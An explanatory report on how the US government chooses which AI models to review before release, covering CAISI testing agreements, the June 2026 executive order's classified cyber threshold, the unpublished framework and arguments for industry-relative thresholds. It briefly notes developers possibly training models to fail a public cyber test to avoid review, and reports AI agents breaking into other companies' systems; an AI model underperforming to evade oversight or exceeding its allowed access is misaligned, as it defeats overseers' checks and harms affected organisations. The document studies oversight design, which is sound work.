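# Using benchmarks to decide which AI models the government reviews, and proposals to review only the industry's best performers

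## What government review of AI models is, and why someone must choose which models to review

Pre-release review is government testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the developer offers it widely, while the developer can still change it. The testers check whether the model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing through voluntary agreements with AI companies. CAISI is too small to test every model that American companies produce, so the government needs a coverage rule, which is a rule for choosing which models or companies are subject to review.

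### What happens in a review

A review begins when a developer gives government testers access to an unreleased model. CAISI evaluates models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. For cybersecurity, testers might ask a model to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. For biology and chemistry, they would check whether the model gives practical help with dangerous laboratory work that an untrained person could not easily get elsewhere.

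A model sold to the public refuses many such requests because its developer has trained it to refuse or has put filters around it. Testers who saw only refusals would learn how well the safeguards work but little about what the model can do without them, which matters because some users will get past the safeguards. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 5, 2026 release from the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Wall Street Journal reported that the newest agreements call for such versions, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and a group of government specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce regularly gives feedback.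 The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

It is less clear what happens after a bad result. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" and a better understanding in government of what AI can do, but its announcement does not give CAISI the power to block a release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight, and that an evaluator which describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government is not independent. That is a fair objection to review as a form of control. Early warning still has some value without a veto, because a developer that learns of a dangerous ability before release can restrict access to it. OpenAI restricted access this way in September 2026, when it said that only a smaller group of testers would get the strongest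 cybersecurity capabilities of its Astra model.

### CAISI and the companies that signed

The Biden administration set up the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security," but Tom's Hardware found the center's core function largely unchanged. By October 2026 the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the name in the May 2026 testing agreements is CAISI.

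OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements, which were announced in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. CAISI has since renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI followed on May 5, 2026. By that day, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft announced a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute at the same time.

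All of this is voluntary. In May 2026 the center had no permanent legal standing, and draft bills to grant it had not passed. In August five Democratic senators asked President Trump to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026).

Meta, the owner of Facebook, was missing from the May list. Tom's Hardware wrote at the time that all five major American frontier labs (labs working on the most capable models) now took part. Seven weeks later, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the New York Times, described Meta as the only major US developer still holding out. The two accounts are consistent only if Meta did not count as a major frontier lab in May, and a rule about whose models to review has to settle such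 questions. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) also reported that the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models.

It is unconfirmed whether Meta has signed a CAISI agreement since then. A company spokesperson said that the White House had invited Meta to talks on voluntary testing on August 4, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). Meta did sign the separate White House accord of September 2026, and its representatives met administration officials about it on December 3. That accord commits companies to internal controls and to an external auditor they hire themselves, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Signing it does not replace a CAISI agreement or show that government testers have had early access to a Meta model.

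### Why the government cannot review everything

CAISI's most obvious limit is money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has also lost staff and had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days in the post. The Washington Post reported that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarized in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to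 White House*.

The case of Burns suggests that qualified people are also in short supply. Hatheway writes that most researchers capable of evaluating the strongest systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A bigger budget would help, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. But even with more money, the government would have few candidates to choose from if it wanted testers with no links to the companies.

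CAISI averaged about two evaluations a month if all of its first 40 or so took place after August 2024. In the first days of September 2026 alone, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and a version of it for cybersecurity work, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models, and OpenAI said that Astra would follow soon. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) called these releases a flurry. Some of them were small updates, and someone must also decide whether those need less testing than a new model.

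Review can also delay a model's release. The administration said in June 2026 that it would ask companies to submit models up to 30 days before their planned release. The real delay may be shorter, because a company can finish other work during those weeks, but even a short delay is unwelcome when rivals launch within days of each other. In their letter, the five senators who wanted permanent testing feared that opaque, case-by-case restrictions on American systems would push customers toward Chinese ones that looked cheaper and more predictable to deploy. They objected more to unpredictability than to testing itself, and a company can plan for a review only if it knows beforehand whether its model is covered.

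### How a test score becomes a threshold

One way to choose is to test models on a short capability benchmark and send only the high scorers to full review. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score and compare AI models.

In a simple cyber task, testers might set up a practice computer that runs a small website. The login form has a known flaw. It passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, so a visitor who types a database command instead of a name can make the database run it. One record in the database holds a secret string of characters. The model gets a connection to the website, an hour of time and a single instruction to report the string. It earns a point if it uses the flaw to get the right string, and nothing otherwise. Security specialists call this format "capture the flag." A benchmark might contain 100 such tasks of rising difficulty,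 and a model that solved 62 of them would score 62 percent.

Scoring of this kind takes little human work because a computer can check the answer. But Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps without human prompting), told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and so miss serious mistakes made along the way. The score also depends on the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers give the model, which researchers together call elicitation.

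A benchmark score becomes a threshold when the government attaches a consequence to it. If the government sets the threshold at 60, it reviews a model that scores 62 but not one that scores 58, although only four tasks separate them. The benchmark ranks the models but doesn't show at what score they become dangerous. To establish that, someone has to argue that a model that solves 60 of these tasks could do harm in the real world that a model that solves 40 could not.

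Benchmarks for government use cover chemistry as well as hacking. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies determine the risk of AI models in chemistry. It was produced through a partnership with CAISSI, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. Meta had bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in June 2025, according to *Life After Llama*, so it owns nearly half of a company whose benchmark might be used to sort Meta's own models. This gives outsiders a reason to ask who writes the tasks and who sees them in advance, though it does not make the benchmark a bad one.

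A coverage rule need not use a benchmark at all. There are four main things on which it can rest:

- An industry-relative threshold takes in only models that score at or near the best score of any company, so that if the leading model solves 90 of the 100 tasks, the model with 62 escapes review.
- A fixed capability threshold takes in every model above a set level of ability, such as 60 points, however well other companies' models perform.
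- Developer-based coverage goes by the size of the company, measured by its revenue or spending, and ignores the score of any particular model.
- A compute threshold goes by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the developer used to train the model.

The rules can give different results for the same model. If a very large company's best model performs worse than its competitors' models, a rule based on revenue would require a review, but a rule based on the industry's best score might not.

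A rule may also treat models differently depending on how developers distribute them. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers set during training), run the model on their own machines and modify it. A closed model stays with its developer or the developer's partners, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. Meta's Llama models were open-weight, and many outside developers built projects on them. Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, is closed. Fortune (2026) judged it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because Meta at first offered programming access only to select partners. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions.

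Whether a model is closed or open-weight matters for review mainly because it affects what can be done after release. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add a filter or withdraw it. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards by training it further, so testing before release is the last chance for a finding to change what people can obtain.

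### Why hacking ability became the trigger

Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, prompted American action. It had found vulnerabilities in software, which are flaws that let an outsider read data or take control of a system. The people who maintain the software can use such a discovery to repair the flaw, but an attacker can exploit it before they do. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of the cybersecurity risk. In Hatheway's view, the decision showed how far the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives, since another company with a similar model could have released it.

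Within weeks, the White House was considering an executive order on vetting new models, the New York Times reported on May 4. One option would have made the National Security Agency one of the overseers. Press accounts said Mythos had prompted the move. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called it a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach, which had favored rapid innovation without guardrails in order to beat China. In June, Trump directed his staff to write tests of how well the most advanced American systems can hack. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems, which gave officials further reason for concern.

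Starting with cyber ability is also practical because a government could measure it sooner. Testers can let a model attack a practice computer from beginning to end and see whether it succeeds. Nobody can safely let a person follow a model's instructions all the way to a working pathogen, so biological tests have to rely more on written questions and on partial or harmless substitutes for the real work. On August 3 a White House official said the details of the cyber tests were final, but the White House did not say which metrics the tests used or how the government would report the results.

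## The US order of June 2026 and the unpublished framework: which models are covered

The cyber tests come from an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order is public, and much of it is about defending government computers. Section 3, which deals with new AI models, gave officials 60 days to build a secret test of hacking ability, set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model," and design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. They met the deadline but have not published the framework, so most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

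### Section 3, step by step

Three cabinet secretaries are in charge. The Treasury Secretary takes part directly. The Secretary of War acts through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acts through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The three secretaries must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the head of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, which already tests models, so the center has no guaranteed role in deciding which ones are covered.

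The officials' first job is to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold. They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so a company might learn how its model did without seeing the tasks. The threshold covers only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would stay below it even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

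The NSA Director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and others in the Department of War. The sentence giving the director this power follows one about setting the threshold and, read literally, doesn't specify who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interpreted the power as also covering decisions about individual models. So did a critique in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which objected that one office would both set the standard and apply it, with "no outside validation." The NSA is a natural choice for measuring hacking ability, since breaking into foreign computer systems is part of its work. But everyone the director must consult also works for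 the executive branch, and outside researchers can't repeat the test to check a result because it is classified.

The second job is to design the framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early to help them find and repair flaws in important systems.

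The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to the trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Press accounts, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, usually describe the period simply as the 30 days before a model's release. If a company planned to give a model to partners on September 1 and to everyone else on September 20, the government's access could begin as early as August 2, 49 days before the public launch. The order sets no minimum period. A draft from May had 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

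Designation also has a use outside review. Section 2 directs Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to get. The tools are meant for federal, state and local government bodies and for organizations that run essential services, including utilities, community banks and hospitals in rural areas. The government therefore treats a covered model as both a possible danger and a tool it wants defenders to have, and a developer might want designation for commercial reasons.

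Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. An official therefore cannot cite Section 3 as the legal basis for a license. The clause does not stop an agency from using another law, because it applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority, such as the power to control exports.

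The order has no procedure for a developer to appeal a score it thinks is wrong, no deadline by which officials must decide, and no way for a model to lose the designation once newer models have overtaken it. Section 5 adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. On paper, a developer can decline to take part, which would be a strong protection if declining had no downside.

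### Two interventions before the framework existed

Government intervention changed the release of several models before officials finished the framework, which is dated July 31. In June it led to the suspension of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also led to a restricted first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company could have checked beforehand whether the framework covered its models. The suspension was temporary, and Anthropic was updating its Fable and Mythos models by early September.

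These cases give reason to doubt the word "voluntary", but they don't show that the companies were pressured. Both companies have also limited access on their own judgment, as with Mythos Preview and Astra, so they may have agreed with the officials. They may also have seen little choice, since a large AI company needs the government's goodwill for contracts and exports. When the company and the government want the same thing, an outsider cannot tell cooperation from pressure. A refusal would be more informative. The nearest example is Meta, which held out against a CAISI agreement, suggesting that a company could refuse testing, at least for a while.

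Better evidence came from a lawsuit over the framework. In October the government had to describe 28 records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarized the descriptions. The records are emails and one Commerce Department letter informing AI labs which trusted partners were cleared to use a covered model before release. Officials drew the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The earliest record is from June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, and the latest is from September 17.

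So the government was clearing some labs' customers before it had a finished rule for doing so. The order calls the choice of partners a collaboration, but if the descriptions are accurate, the customers needed government clearance, and a lab seems to have had little recourse if a customer did not get it.

In an August 2026 letter, senators asked what standards the administration uses to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They listed restrictions on development, release, export, access by foreign nationals, access by customers and continued deployment. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

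Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that brought the lawsuit, made a stronger claim in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It wrote that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could have them. The emails give some support to the claim about customers. The claim about releases goes further than the order's text, which gives no one the power to forbid a launch, although the June suspension suggests that officials can sometimes stop one anyway.

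### What the framework reportedly contains

In late July, it was still unclear exactly how the review process would work, what "frontier model" meant and whether the scheme was truly voluntary, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On August 4, administration officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies.

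Details reached the press within two days. Three people familiar with the policy spoke to Politico for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Nolan relied on other press reports and on her own sources, one of whom was familiar with the briefing. None of these people were named. The accounts agree, but only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, so the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. The right-hand column of the table comes entirely from these accounts.

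| Question | Text of the June order | Framework, according to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| How capable must the model be? | Above a classified threshold on cyber tests | "State-of-the-art," and a national security risk |
| Does the developer's country matter? | No mention | The focus is on US developers |
| Does the form of release matter? | No mention | Closed models only, with open-weight models exempt |
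| When does the government get access? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release |
| Who does the review? | "The Federal Government" | Various administration officials, with no single agency in charge |

The first row matters most for the choice of coverage rule. The order's threshold seems to be a fixed level of capability, while the framework's term "state-of-the-art" seems to depend on how a model compares with the rest of the industry. Nolan's source said the framework does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk."

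Suppose the NSA's test has 100 tasks and the NSA sets the threshold for designation at 60. The best American model solves 90, and another company's best model solves 70. Under the order's text alone, both are covered frontier models. If the framework also requires a score near the best in the industry, the second model is not covered. If "state-of-the-art" only means something like "recent and advanced," it is still covered. Nobody outside the briefings can say which reading is right, and the companies that attended may not know either.

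According to press reports, again based on unnamed sources, the framework would probably cover models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, might fall outside it because their best models trail the leaders. Meta attended the August 4 meeting, but that is weak evidence that its models would be covered, because Nvidia, known mainly for its chips, attended too. If both companies were exempt, the government could still see xAI's models early through xAI's CAISI agreement, but Meta may not have such an agreement. If the test is relative, either company could come under review as soon as it released a model that matched the leaders.

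Nolan also reported that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early versions. This lets the government test nearly the same model that customers will get, but a developer who learns of a problem at that stage has less time to fix it and more money depending on the launch date.

During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Axios reported that the company's own employees would have limited access. If that is right, review would restrict a company's internal work as well as delay the release, because AI labs use their unreleased models for their own work, including research on the next model. It would also extend government oversight to internal use, which most proposals have missed. One of the models involved in the break-ins by OpenAI's agents that summer was unreleased, so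 a rule covering only publicly released models would not have applied to it.

### The exemption for open-weight models

The order does not distinguish between open-weight and closed models. The framework apparently introduced that distinction, which is the best-supported of the reported details because Politico's three sources and Nolan's sources all described it.

Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the most advanced abilities of the top American ones. If the framework covers only state-of-the-art models, open-weight models that trail the leaders are already outside it and don't need a separate exemption. The exemption makes a difference only when an open-weight model catches up, and then the government would skip a model as capable as the ones it reviews. Early testing would also be most useful then, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is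 released.

Exempting open-weight models still has practical reasons behind it. The framework relies mainly on staged release, first to the government, then to trusted partners and then to everyone else. A developer can easily stage the release of a closed model by controlling who has an account, but doing so with open weights is riskier because any partner who has the file can leak it. Many of the strongest open-weight models are also Chinese. Nolan pointed out that the exemption seems to leave out the models Washington worries about most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but a voluntary American framework would have no power over these companies even without the exemption. In practice, the exemption affects American developers and any others that would have been willing to take part.

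These developers disagree about whether the exemption helps them. Some people told Nolan that it would benefit companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved." Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. The fear about customers is plausible because trusted partners, such as banks and utilities, that get early access to a closed model through a government program have a reason to build their defenses around it before considering an open alternative.

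On August 14, Mark MacCarthy argued in Tech Policy Press that the review should apply to open-weight models instead of exempting them, and Protect Democracy (2026) cited his article in a court declaration. It is unclear how the exemption would apply to a company like Meta, which might open-source later versions of Muse Spark. If releasing the weights is enough to avoid review, the framework gives companies an incentive to release them, even though they can't withdraw them later.

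### Should the framework be secret?

On September 9, 28 organizations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity and R Street on the right to the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left. Gold (2026) first reported the letter in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for national security, but they wanted it to release the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

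The groups' main argument was about accountability. They wrote that seeing the most powerful models first gives the government the power to deny or restrict the public's access. They also argued about competition. If only the largest companies know the rules, those companies can plan around them and perhaps shape them, while smaller and open-source labs have to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller companies were mostly absent when officials previewed the framework. The groups added that Congress could hardly write a good law on testing without seeing the process already in use.

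The White House has made little public case for secrecy beyond its legal claims. A Semafor columnist came closest to defending it. He agreed with critics that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods, but he thought the framework's real use was to give the government a head start on what was coming. That could help with both attack and defense in cyberspace, which a government would want to keep private anyway. He also thought there was little to hide yet, because the science of testing models is still so immature. If he is right about that, the case for secrecy is weaker, since publishing the framework would reveal little.

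Two arguments for keeping a cyber test secret are stronger. First, the tasks could help attackers. A list of the break-ins that the NSA considers a good measure of dangerous ability would show criminals and foreign governments which techniques to try, and the results would show which model to use. Second, developers could train for a public test. Because a model below the threshold avoids review, a company might want a low score and could train its model to fail those tasks while keeping the rest of its hacking ability. A company could also inflate its score by practicing on the tasks, which is the usual worry about public tests. In either case, the score would no longer measure the model's dangerous ability accurately.

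Both arguments are good reasons to hide the tasks but much weaker reasons to hide the rest. Telling companies that the rule covers only closed models, what "state-of-the-art" means and how long a decision takes would not help anyone break into a computer. The exact threshold is a harder case because it might reveal something about what the NSA regards as dangerous. The order calls for a classified benchmark but contains nothing about classifying the framework.

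On August 7, Protect Democracy asked the Commerce Department for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, and gave the agency 20 business days to respond (Protect Democracy, 2026). The group sued on September 1 and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have forced a faster answer. It argued in its complaint that the records would lose their value within weeks, because models were already going through the process and Congress was about to decide on related legal protections (Protect Democracy, 2026).

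The government's first response to Protect Democracy's request came quickly. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), a post by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, reports that the government had produced 132 pages of records by September 15. The pages contained little and did not settle what the framework says. Also on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority for the program, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse.

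On October 30, the government refused to release the key documents, despite an agreement the administration had reached with the group in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Officials had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. They also had to supply an index describing each withheld record, which revealed 28 messages about trusted partners, the framework itself, and a May 24 draft of the executive order. The index contains no record described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

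The government mainly argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security." It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of companies' customer lists, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. The confidentiality of customer lists is the easiest of these grounds to defend. A company that gave the White House its customers' names in confidence would not expect them to be published, and an attacker might want to know which banks and utilities had early access to a powerful model.

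The framework is a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models." A document that short can hardly contain a benchmark of hacking tasks, so most of the argument about helping attackers does not apply to it. It could contain the threshold or a description of the abilities that concern the NSA, but officials could black out those passages, which is roughly the compromise the coalition had offered. The government says it can't reasonably separate and release any part of the text. That is a strong claim, since officials have already gone through the document with several private companies. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the claim by November 6.

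The draft order is also the only record that the government cited on its legal authority for the framework. Protect Democracy maintains that the administration had no legal authority at all. A purely voluntary program needs little authority, since officials don't need a statute to ask a company for a favor. They would need more if they were in effect deciding when a company may sell its product and to whom.

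### Since October 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the White House had released or amended the framework. No official had publicly named any model as a covered frontier model, not even Astra, whose cyber capabilities OpenAI itself had restricted. The emails to the labs indicate that at least one covered model exists, but the index does not identify it.

The administration has turned to other arrangements, beginning with the accord that six companies signed on September 29. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the White House had apparently gone in the opposite direction from the June order, toward what the president called self-policing. The accord covers whole companies, regardless of benchmark scores, so it includes Meta and SpaceX, the two developers whose models the framework may leave out. At the December 3 meeting,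 the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, now leads a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced it on October 4 and gave it 120 days to report on the risks of AI and on what responsibility the federal government should have for the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. The report should arrive in February 2027. That would be a natural time to revise the coverage rule, though nothing in the public accounts commits the task force to doing so. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group has already told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

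In November the White House named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace Sean Cairncross as National Cyber Director, according to Boston 25 News' *The Latest*. Her new office helps choose trusted partners, and the NSA Director must consult her on the threshold. CAISI, the civilian center that tests models, has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported, and in August Congress began to ask why its reports on particular AI systems had stopped. The public currently can't see the rule for choosing models or CAISI's findings about the models it has tested.

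Congress may be able to change that. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. Freedom of Information Act exemptions do not apply to requests from Congress, so a committee could ask for the seven pages directly, although the White House might resist. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put oversight of the most advanced models in a civilian agency. She told Nolan that this work should happen where it "can be seen and questioned." Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by December 1.

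## The case for reviewing only the industry's highest-performing models

If the press accounts of the framework are right, the government will review the best closed American models and leave out companies whose best models trail them. Some AI companies asked for roughly this in July 2026, while officials were still drafting the framework. Their reasons were probably partly commercial, but such a rule also has a serious argument in its favor, mostly about where a small number of testers can do the most good.

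### What the companies asked for

By early July the government was negotiating with AI companies over benchmarks and timelines for releasing advanced models, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). The companies disagreed about whose models the government should review. On July 28, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were quietly lobbying to require "lagging competitors like Meta and SpaceXAI" to comply too. Some of those rivals wanted the government to focus on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which people in the industry considered the most capable and therefore potentially the most dangerous.

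This is the only known account of anyone in the industry asking the government to review only the leaders, and it doesn't name the rivals who asked. Meta and SpaceX are the obvious candidates, because OpenAI and Anthropic wanted them included, but neither has publicly proposed it. The request also singled out two companies, so it would have become outdated as soon as another caught up, whereas a rule based on scores would cover the newcomer automatically.

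The framework seems to have ended up closer to what the unnamed rivals wanted. The Wall Street Journal's sources described a rule for closed American models with "state-of-the-art capabilities in cybersecurity and hacking based on performance benchmarks" (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems (*Scoop*, 2026).

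This outcome is a little surprising, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all given the administration feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have lost a second argument, because the framework exempted powerful open-weight models, which they had been warning policymakers about, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, had said that heavier scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competitors. There is no evidence that lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic's rivals decided the matter, and the administration had its own reasons for keeping the review small.

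Each side asked for the rule that suited its business. Reviewing only the leaders' models delays only the leaders, while reviewing everyone's also delays companies that are already behind. Who supported the proposal is therefore a poor basis for judging it.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its account, none of the companies calls for reviewing only the leading models, though Google comes closest. Google proposes that developers certify their own models to a new industry-funded body before a "significantly more capable" release. If that means more capable than anything on the market, the proposal resembles an industry-relative threshold. If it means more capable than the developer's own previous model, a company far behind the leaders would also have to certify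 whenever it made a big improvement.

Meta opposes pre-release review of any company's models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed that companies instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reports that he also advised Trump against an industry standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, had suggested that such a body test advanced models before deployment. Exempting companies behind the leaders would therefore give Meta only part of what it wants.

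### How the rule works

Neither the government nor any company has published a formula for "state-of-the-art." The simplest version of an industry-relative threshold uses two numbers. Let M be the best score that any company's model has achieved on the test, and let d be a margin that the government chooses. The rule covers a model with score s if

s ≥ M − d.

Suppose Companies A to E have models that score 82, 79, 74, 61 and 58 out of 100, and the government sets d at 5. The cutoff is 82 − 5 = 77, so the rule covers Companies A and B. The table shows what happens when all five companies release better models six months later, with two other coverage rules for comparison.

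| | First round | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's best model | 82 | 95 |
| Company B's best model | 79 | 91 |
| Company C's best model | 74 | 82 |
| Company D's best model | 61 | 70 |
| Company E's best model | 58 | 66 |
| Cutoff when d = 5 | 77 | 90 |
| Models covered by the relative rule | 2 | 2 |
| Models covered by a fixed line at 60 | 4 | 5 |
| Models covered if the government reviews each company's best | 5 | 5 |

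If the government reviews only the highest-performing models, it might review Company A's model, which scores 82, but not a model from Company C that gets the same score six months later. A critic would call this absurd, since the later model is just as able to break into a bank. A supporter would answer that people have already had access to a model that good and have had time to prepare for another.

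The margin can also be expressed as time. Company A gained 13 points in six months, or slightly more than 2 points a month, so a 5-point margin covers companies up to about ten weeks behind. Company C took six months to match Company A's first score and is well outside the margin. If progress sped up, 5 points would represent less time, and the rule would begin to exempt companies only a few weeks behind.

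A rule with no margin would cover only Company A. Company B could then launch a nearly identical product while Company A waited up to 30 days for the government to finish its review. Adding a margin would subject close competitors to the same review. It would also keep a difference of a point or two, which might be luck, from determining who gets reviewed.

The formula always covers at least one model, however harmless, because some model always has the best score. If the best model in the industry solved only 12 of the 100 tasks, the government would still have to review it. A fixed minimum would correct this defect by requiring a model to score near the top and also above, say, 60. The reported framework seems similar, since a covered model must be both state-of-the-art and a national security risk. With a minimum of 60, the rule would still cover Companies A and B in both rounds, but it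 would cover no company if no model scored above 60.

### Where testers learn the most

The practical argument for the rule is that testers are scarce, and requiring fewer reviews gives them more time for each. Suppose the government has 36 weeks of testers' time for the two rounds in the table. The relative rule requires four full reviews, so each can take nine weeks. The fixed line at 60 requires nine reviews, which leaves four weeks for each. Reviewing every company's best model requires ten, which leaves about three and a half weeks for each.

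The extra weeks are most useful for a model that can do something new. Nobody has a ready-made test for an ability that no earlier model had, so testers have to write new tasks, try different tools and let the model work longer. Company A's 95-point model needs this kind of work. For Company C's 82-point model, testers could mostly repeat the tests they ran on Company A's model six months before, and would probably learn much less.

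The rule reduces the number of full reviews but not the number of benchmark runs, which take fewer resources. The government still has to score every model to find out which are within 5 points of the best, and companies can't run the test themselves because it is classified. Officials could avoid some runs by skipping companies whose results on public tests were far below the leaders'.

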